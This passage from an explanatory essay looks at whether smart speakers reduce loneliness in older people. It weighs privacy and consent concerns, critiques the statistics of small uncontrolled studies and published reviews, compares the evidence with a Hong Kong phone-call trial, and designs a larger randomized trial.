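Relatives often set up the speaker. If a daughter uses her own account, the recordings are saved there. She can listen to her father asking about a symptom he hasn't mentioned to her, and he can't delete the recording without her help.

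Researchers can see just as much. In the first Nebraska study, Jones and colleagues extracted every request that the residents had made to their Echos. Because people told the device when they came home or went to bed, the log was a rough diary of their days. Mahmood and colleagues' recorder could also capture remarks that people had not addressed to the device. Participants had agreed to take part, and such records are more accurate than memory, but people who knew about them may have held back lonelier remarks.

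Older people object less to having their information collected than to losing control over where it goes. Larubbio and colleagues summarize interview studies in which older adults wanted assistants to learn their preferences and health history. Participants saw assistants as a way to ask about subjects they might not raise with a doctor or relative, such as drug use, sex, isolation and dementia. They wanted companies to share data only with people who needed it. Some wanted to stop an assistant from mentioning private matters while someone they didn't trust was in the room, though few devices can detect when that is the case. Many found privacy policies hard to find and harder to understand.

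The wish for privacy conflicts with the wish for a more personal assistant, which has to know a good deal about its user. Better conversation will probably sharpen this conflict. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, far higher than any other measure of attachment, and talking to a warm version raised it further. Alexa+ encourages this kind of talk and stores some of it.

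Privacy from family members and care staff is a harder problem than privacy from companies, because relatives and staff know the person and can act on what they learn. A mother who tells her speaker that she fell may lose the chance to decide whether her son should know. Larubbio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers showed older people storyboards of an assistant that could share information with their carers. The older people thought the assistant should work for them for as long as possible and tell others more only if their health declined. *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden* is a 2026 study of how older people see assistive robots. Of the roles in its title, carer and warden are the hardest to keep apart here, because people may disagree about which one describes a device that reports a missed meal.

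Clara Xie, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Calgary, told Sweatman that nobody knows what should happen to the secrets and personal data in a companion robot when its owner dies. She is working on this question with older people. It also applies to smart speaker accounts. An owner might want her grandson to have the childhood stories she told the speaker, but not the private questions she asked it at night.

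### Consent, and comfort from a machine

Astell and Clayton excluded anyone with a diagnosis of dementia. They told their participants that the speaker would record their voices, invited them to discuss it with their families and asked for written consent. Few people who receive a speaker as a present go through a similar process. A relative accepts the terms on a phone, and the person who will live with the speaker may never see them. The speaker may also record visitors, who are not asked for consent.

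Consent can also go out of date. A man who understood the arrangement at 78 may not remember it at 86, when the device is collecting more about his health. The older people who saw the storyboards suggest settling in advance who may learn what, and when. But someone still has to decide when the agreed time has come, and that will often be the relative who wants the information.

Strict rules would also deny some people a device they value. If only people who fully understood a device could have one, Rose could not have had a companion she could tell her story to as often as she wanted. Relatives and staff already choose the music, meals and company of people with dementia, and one can argue that a talking device is no different if it plainly soothes them. The counterargument is that a talking device, unlike a radio, collects what people tell it.

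People also disagree about whether it is wrong for a voice assistant to comfort its owner by seeming to care. A neighbour's "good night" is worth having partly because the neighbour would notice if you were not there in the morning. A speaker that uses the same words has no such concern, so on this view its owner is comforted by something false, which the manufacturer encouraged by giving it a warm voice. Zhang and colleagues make no moral criticism, but they argue that a chatbot may not bring the same benefits as relationships between people, which involve give and take and shared experience.

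Defenders answer that most users know they are talking to a machine. The participant who felt a kinship with Alexa knew this, as did the people in South Korea who play the piano for an AI caller. Similarly, being moved by a novel does not mean a reader has been deceived. Protecting competent adults from a harmless pleasure can also be condescending, though companies can be condescending too. In interviews that Larubbio and colleagues cite, some older people found toy-like robots infantilizing, while a robotic dog won praise for the control and empathy it offered.

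The objection that voice assistants deceive people therefore depends largely on whether the comfort relies on a false belief. It mostly doesn't apply to people who know what the speaker is, for whom the remaining practical question is whether the device is replacing human contact, but it does apply to people who can't hold on to that knowledge. The calls in cloned voices show how serious the deception could become. Noufi and Ravi's participants could enjoy a copy of a sister's voice knowing it was a copy, but a woman with dementia might believe that her sister had phoned, and wait for her to visit.

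## What small and uncontrolled studies can show

Most of the studies reporting that voice assistants improve well-being had a few dozen participants at most, questioned them before and after they used a device, and had no comparison group. Landucci and colleagues describe a 2024 review of 22 studies of voice assistants and older people. The studies had 284 participants in total, an average of about 13 per study, and none examined effects on quality of life or health.

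In a small study, the average change depends heavily on who happened to take part. Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to the device. Recruiting more people makes the average more precise but doesn't show what caused the change.

### How precise is a result from 15 people?

In the Nebraska study by Yan and colleagues, for example, the published figures are enough to calculate the margin of error. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.22 points on a scale from 1 to 5, with a t statistic of 2.57. A t statistic is the average change divided by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary between groups of the same size, so the standard error is 0.22 divided by 2.57, or 0.086. For 15 people, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.14 standard errors to either side of the average, from about 0.04 to 0.40 points.

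The questionnaire had eight questions. A fall of 0.04 would mean that about one resident in three changed a single answer by one step. A fall of 0.40 would mean that the typical resident changed three answers. The result is compatible with either. (The article describes dividing each person's total by 20. Eight answers of up to 5 points add up to 40 at most, which would make 2.0 the highest possible score, below the reported average of 2.20. The researchers must have divided by eight.)

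Statistically significant results from small studies also tend to overstate the effect. With 15 people and this much variation, a fall had to reach about 0.18 to be significant. If the true fall was 0.10, any study of this size that reported a significant fall would have overstated it by at least 80%. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish significant results, so readers will mostly see the overstated ones.

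The link between loneliness and time spent with the device is even less certain. The correlation of 0.46 (two-sided p about 0.08) has a 95% interval from about -0.07 to 0.79, which includes both no link and a very strong one. After Yan and colleagues adjusted for age and gender, the correlation rose to 0.51, but the two-sided p-value was still above 0.07. Estimating a correlation of this size to within 0.1 would take about 240 people.

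### Did the two Nebraska studies have the same participants?

Jones and colleagues (2021) and Yan and colleagues (2024) reported almost the same fall in loneliness. The groups they studied are suspiciously alike, so the later result may not confirm the earlier one.

| | Jones and colleagues (2021) | Yan and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 15 |
| Women / men | 11 / 5 | 11 / 4 |
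| White / Black | 15 / 1 | 15 / 0 |
| Age range | 77 to 96 | 77 to 96 |
| Average age (standard deviation) | 85.2 (5.02) | 85.2 (4.84) |
| Loneliness at the start (standard deviation) | 2.22 (0.42) | 2.20 (0.43) |
| Loneliness after four weeks (standard deviation) | 1.99 (0.45) | 1.98 (0.46) |

The procedures match too, including the reminders that researchers sent on days 7, 14 and 21 to people who used the Echo too little. The same University of Nebraska award paid for the work in both articles, and Valerie Jones and Changmin Yan are authors of both.

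If the smaller group is the larger one minus a single person, that person would have been a Black man whose loneliness score fell from about 2.5 to about 2.1. These are ordinary scores, and removing them reproduces the averages and standard deviations that Yan and colleagues published.

The ages match less well. Removing one person without changing the average age would have raised the standard deviation to about 5.2, but Yan and colleagues report 4.84. Either one of the articles contains an error or the groups differed by more than one person. Jones and colleagues also recruited at one independent living facility, while Yan and colleagues mention facilities in different cities. The two studies probably had largely the same participants, but these differences leave some doubt. Yan and colleagues cite the 2021 article as previous research that their results support.

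Whether the two articles cover the same participants matters because two independent studies would be much better evidence than one. If all 31 participants were different people, the combined interval for the fall in loneliness would be roughly 0.10 to 0.35. If they were mostly the same people, the interval is still 0.04 to 0.40, and the second article only adds a new analysis of the first one's data. In that case, reviewers who treat the articles as separate studies would count the same residents twice.

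### How many people does a trial need?

Researchers usually plan a trial so that it has an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect. When a trial compares two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about 15.7 divided by the square of the standardized effect size, d. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting an effect half as large therefore takes four times as many people.

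| Effect size (d) | Where it comes from | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | The effect the IVAM-ED researchers planned for | about 34 |
| 0.41 | The published IVAM-ED effect on mental distress | about 94 |
| 0.28 | The effect on loneliness in the Tokyo trial | about 200 |
| 0.20 | A conventional "small" effect | about 390 |

In IVAM-ED, the Brazilian diabetes trial, Matzenbacher and colleagues had 56 people per group. That was enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.68, even if a fifth of participants dropped out. The effect they found was smaller, and the chance of detecting an effect of that size was only a little over half. Even if the speaker really did work that well, an exact repeat of the trial would have a good chance of finding nothing significant.

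With the effect size of 0.26 calculated from the spread of the starting scores, a trial would need about 230 people per group, not 94. The larger figure applies if the researchers compare only the final scores, and the smaller if they also account for how distressed each person was at the start. People differ a great deal from one another but much less from their own earlier scores, so having participants complete a questionnaire before the device arrives can reduce the number of people needed by more than half.

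### Why scores can fall without help from the device

High scores tend to move back towards the average on a second measurement, which is called regression to the mean. If the correlation between the two measurements is 0.7, a group that starts one standard deviation above average will fall by an average of 0.3 standard deviations without any help, slightly more than the whole effect in Tokyo.

Regression to the mean matters more when a programme seeks out lonely, frail or isolated people, as in PyeongChang. It probably explains little of the average fall in loneliness in the Nebraska study, because the researchers did not choose residents for being lonely.

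It also affects comparisons within a study. In the study of 291 older people living alone, frequent users became less lonely, but Landucci and colleagues note that people who were lonelier at the start used the speaker more often. Frequent users therefore had more room to improve, and some of their improvement would probably have happened anyway.

For someone who lives alone, a weekly phone call from researchers, as in the Georgia study by McCloud and colleagues, could also help by itself. Yan and colleagues tried to limit this effect by visiting only at the start and after four weeks, and in between contacting only the people who weren't using the Echo enough.

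The researchers' reminders are a problem because they prompted some of the residents' use of the Echo, and someone who gets a speaker as a birthday present has no duty to use it.

A new device is also interesting for a while, and four weeks is too short to tell whether the interest lasts. In Houston, depression scores fell in the first six weeks with an Echo Show and then rose again.

Finally, participants may want to please the researchers. In the Nebraska study, a member of the research team used a single visit to give the resident the loneliness questionnaire, install the Echo and teach her how to use it. Even mild gratitude toward the researchers could have produced the entire result four weeks later.

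A control group deals with some of these problems but not all of them.

| Why scores might fall | Does a control group on a waiting list remove it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | Yes | |
| Changes of season, recovery from illness or grief | Yes | |
| Attention from researchers | Only if the control group gets the same visits and calls | Brief contact on a fixed schedule for everyone |
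| Required use | No | Letting people use the device as little as they like |
| Novelty | No | Measuring again after a year |
| Wish to please | No | Independent interviewers who don't know who has a device, and some outcomes that don't rely on answers |

Comparison groups don't always improve much without the device. In the Tokyo trial, most of the fall in loneliness remained after comparison with the control group. But in a larger study by Landucci and colleagues, the comparison showed almost no added benefit from a smart speaker. All 170 participants used a phone app and wearable devices for depression and healthy habits, and some also accepted a speaker with medicine reminders, exercises and quizzes. The researchers matched these people with others who had declined the speaker but had similar depression scores. Over six months, changes in depression and in five of six health behaviours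 did not differ between the two groups. Only dietary variety improved more with the speaker.

### Who is missing

Even a precise and unbiased result applies only to the kind of people who took part. In Jang and colleagues' PyeongChang study, 556 people in the researchers' database met the criteria for frailty and either lived alone or had a low income. The researchers excluded 128 for poor hearing, 59 for cognitive impairment and 19 because they were expected to live less than a year. Of the 350 who remained, 250 refused. The 100 who took part were 18% of those the programme was meant for.

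Jang and colleagues argue that they limited selection bias by including everyone in the database who was eligible. This kept the researchers from picking favourable cases, but people could still select themselves by refusing. The 250 who refused may have disliked the idea of a speaker, had enough company already or felt too low to bother. Whether a speaker would have helped them depends partly on which of these reasons applied.

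Refusals matter a good deal for a local government deciding whether to buy speakers for everyone. Participants' depression scores fell by 1.66 points on the 27-point PHQ-9. If the programme caused all of that fall and the other people on the list got no benefit, the average improvement across all 556 would be about 0.3 points.

Nearly a quarter of the people on the list were excluded because of poor hearing. Poor hearing also makes conversation with other people harder, so some of them may have been among the loneliest. Other studies also excluded people who might have had trouble taking part. Jones and colleagues required normal results on a memory test. IVAM-ED excluded people with severe hearing or cognitive problems and anyone without Wi-Fi at home. Landucci and colleagues supplied an internet connection to those who needed one but excluded people with dementia.

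The studies also include few men who live alone. Only six of the 100 participants in PyeongChang were men living alone, whereas men make up about a third of Americans aged 65 and over who live alone.

People who worry about privacy are probably also missing from these studies. Corbett and colleagues report that privacy did not emerge as a theme in the studies they reviewed, and suggest that older people who minded an always-listening device had declined to take part. If so, participants in small volunteer studies will tend to be comfortable with the device, even if other older people are not.

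### What the reviews found

Reviews of this research mostly reach positive conclusions. Corbett and colleagues wrote that many older users see the devices as companions and that the devices reduce loneliness, though they also called the science "in its infancy". Their database search found only four articles, none of them suitable. Six of the seven studies they reviewed came from their own libraries and one from a reference list. One of the seven was their own. Studies the team did not already know about had little chance of being included.

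In a larger review, *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation of Older Adults Through Voice Assistants*, Marziali, Franceschetti and colleagues (2024) included 16 articles and rated five as high quality, nine as medium and two as poor. But the tool they used is meant for sources that do not report original data, and a good score does not show that a study can measure an effect on loneliness. The 16 articles include a plan for a study not yet carried out, a conference talk about a project's aims, a talk on the design of a talking flowerpot, and a test of four commercial assistants. They also include Corbett and colleagues' review and, separately, one of the seven studies in it. Only one of the 16, the 2021 Nebraska study, reported a change on a loneliness questionnaire. Marziali and colleagues acknowledge that loneliness was a minor theme in most of the articles, yet they describe the findings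 on it as positive and promising.

*Voice assistants' influence on loneliness in older adults* (2024), a systematic review in *Disability and Rehabilitation: Assistive Technology*, found 13 relevant studies, 11 of which reported less loneliness. Most of the 13 studies were quasi-experimental, meaning that researchers did not assign people to groups at random. Samples were small and mostly female, and few researchers used standardized tests.

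Counting positive studies can be misleading when most have no control group. Even if a device does nothing, its users' loneliness might fall by 0.2 standard deviations over the study period because of regression to the mean, attention and politeness. If it did, and the correlation between participants' first and second scores were 0.7, about 84% of studies with 15 participants each would find a lower average at the end. The studies in the review may have measured a real effect, but a useless device could have produced the same percentage of positive results.

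Dino, Leinbach and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults*, reviewed 20 studies, most often with 11 to 20 participants. They conclude that smart speakers were consistently associated with less loneliness and depression, particularly among people living alone. They gave eight studies a quality score of 100%, another eight 80% and four 60%, using a checklist with different standards for each type of study. An interview study can therefore score 100% if the researchers collected and interpreted the interviews well, although interviews can't show how much the device changed anyone's loneliness.

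The evidence for a benefit is weaker when reviewers accept only randomized trials. A 2026 meta-analysis by Meier, Buchtova and colleagues, *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness*, screened 1,089 records and found seven trials with 580 participants of all ages. The search covered technologies such as apps, video calls and robots. People who received the technology ended up 0.21 standard deviations less lonely than the control groups, but the confidence interval ran from 0.59 less lonely to 0.17 more lonely, so the trials did not establish that the technology helped.

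The results also varied a lot from one trial to the next. Meier and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a future trial could range from a very large improvement (1.14 standard deviations) to a sizeable worsening (0.63 standard deviations). This fits the view that "technology" is too broad a category, since it includes things as different as a video call with a daughter and a meditation app.

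The seven trials averaged 83 participants, or about 41 per group. If the true effect was 0.21, a trial that size would have had only about a one in six chance of detecting it. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that technology doesn't work. Meier and colleagues searched for trials only up to August 2024, before the Tokyo and IVAM-ED results were published. Adding the Tokyo trial would probably move the average towards a benefit, but no one has yet published results from a randomized trial of an ordinary voice assistant with loneliness as the main outcome.

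### Compared with a telephone call

A welfare office considering smart speakers might ask whether regular phone calls would help the same people more. The best evidence comes from HEAL-HOA, a randomized trial in Hong Kong with 12 months of follow-up, reported in *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The trial had 1,151 participants, about ten times as many as IVAM-ED. All were 65 or over, lonely, poor and living alone, and none had internet at home, so most smart speaker studies could not have included them. Researchers found them partly by knocking on doors in 102 public housing estates, and 60% of eligible people agreed to take part.

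Volunteers aged 50 to 70, who were lonely themselves, rang each participant twice a week for four weeks. The calls lasted half an hour, which comes to four hours of conversation per person. Participants received one of three kinds of call:

- behavioural activation, in which the volunteer helped the person plan activities that mattered to them
- mindfulness, with breathing, relaxation and attention exercises
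- befriending, a friendly chat about the news, holidays or how to avoid scams

After a year, the behavioural activation and mindfulness groups each scored about 0.7 points lower on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale than the group that received befriending calls. Both differences were statistically significant, but the effect size was 0.11. A trial that compared two groups at the end would need about 1,300 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

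The befriending group, whose members only had a chat, also improved. The average score across all participants was about 51.3 at the start. After adjustment, it was 48.8 in the befriending group and 48.0 in each of the other groups, so the befriending group improved roughly three-quarters as much as the others.

The trial can't show how much of the befriending group's improvement came from friendly conversation, because nobody went without calls. The improvement could also be due to regression to the mean, since the researchers had selected everyone for being lonely. Hong Kong also lifted its COVID-19 restrictions during the trial, which Tang, Jiang and colleagues think may have helped. *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a 2026 review, provides better evidence for friendly calls. It describes a programme during the pandemic in which trained lay callers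 who focused on empathy reduced loneliness, depression and anxiety over a short period.

The trial's weak point is dropout. By 12 months, 61% of participants had left, partly because restrictions delayed the volunteers' training. Dropout ranged from 50% in the befriending group to 70% in the mindfulness group. Among people who had followed the programme, neither kind of structured call did significantly better than befriending. Tang, Jiang and colleagues also report effect sizes of 0.35 and 0.43 among participants whose loneliness had fallen by at least 2.86 points, the smallest change they considered meaningful. These figures are poor evidence of benefit, because the researchers selected participants by how much they had improved.

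HEAL-HOA also shows how hard it is to establish why an intervention works. The researchers tested whether the calls reduced loneliness by increasing social contact. Contact explained 14% to 18% of the effect, and the confidence intervals almost reached zero even with more than a thousand participants. Yan and colleagues tested a similar causal chain, from words spoken to time spent to less loneliness, in 15 people.

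The Tokyo robot's 3.1-point advantage over its control group is not directly comparable with the Hong Kong calls' 0.7-point advantage on the same scale, because the Tokyo control group received nothing, while the Hong Kong comparison group received four hours of friendly conversation. A smart speaker would probably also look more effective compared with nothing than with a weekly call. The choice of comparison should depend on what the speaker would replace.

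### A trial that could settle the question

The main question is whether an ordinary smart speaker makes older people who live alone less lonely. A good trial would also test where any benefit comes from and whether a phone call would work as well. Researchers would need to assign people at random to four groups.

| Group | What people would receive | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Short check-in calls, and a speaker after the trial | What happens without a device |
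| Command-based speaker | The same check-in calls, plus a speaker with music, reminders and calls to family | Whether a basic speaker helps |
| Speaker with a large language model | The same, plus open conversation | Whether conversation adds anything |
| Volunteer calls | The same check-in calls, plus a weekly half-hour chat with a person | Whether human contact does more |

Detecting an effect as large as the one in Tokyo would take about 200 people per group at the end. If 30% dropped out, the researchers would have to enrol about 285 per group, or 1,140 across four groups. HEAL-HOA enrolled 1,151, so a trial of this size is possible, but it would be expensive.

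A trial of that size would be good for comparing a speaker with no speaker, but less good for comparing a speaker with a phone call. If speakers and calls differed as little as the kinds of call in Hong Kong did, the trial would miss the difference. It could still estimate the difference to within about 0.2 standard deviations either way, or about 0.14 if the researchers adjusted for starting scores and these predicted the final scores well. That estimate would be useful to a welfare office if it showed that a speaker is not much worse than a weekly call.

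The researchers should recruit by knocking on doors, as in Hong Kong, rather than rely only on volunteers from retirement communities. They should supply internet connections, offer a screen with captions to people who hear poorly, and make a special effort to recruit men. They should also let anyone who declines explain why. Participants should score at least moderately high on loneliness, and comparing them with a waiting-list group would account for regression to the mean.

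After one or two lessons, participants should be free to ignore the speaker. The trial should last a year so that any novelty has time to wear off, with questionnaires at one, three, six and twelve months.

The main outcome should be loneliness on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, which the researchers should name in a public registry before enrolling anyone. They should also publish every outcome they register, which has not always happened in this field. Interviewers from outside the project should ask the questions without knowing who has a speaker. Participants will know whether they have one, but researchers can withhold which group they expect to do best. HEAL-HOA's interviewers did not know who had received which calls, and its participants did not know the researchers' hypotheses.

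Studies should include some outcomes that do not depend on people's opinions, such as pharmacy records, phone and visit logs, and whether the person still lives at home at the end of the year. Tracking depression, quality of life and the ability to do everyday tasks would show whether the speaker helps in ways that a loneliness scale does not measure.

To detect harms, the researchers should count visits and calls from relatives and care staff in every group, because a speaker that eases loneliness might not be worth having if the family stays away. They should ask about missed medicines after an internet failure, heavy use that people regret, money spent by mistake, and times when someone learned something the owner wanted to keep private. They should also contact people who gave up the speaker, and ask those who lost it through a fault or a cancelled service how they felt about losing it.

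The product may change during the trial. In June 2023, Google switched off the feature that ran ElderTree on its smart displays, and Landucci and colleagues had to stop recruiting four months early and cut the programme short for eight participants. The voice, memory or manner of an assistant built on a language model could change several times in a year. Researchers would need either an agreement with the manufacturer to keep one version running or their own software, and they should record every update so they can check whether people's answers changed afterwards.
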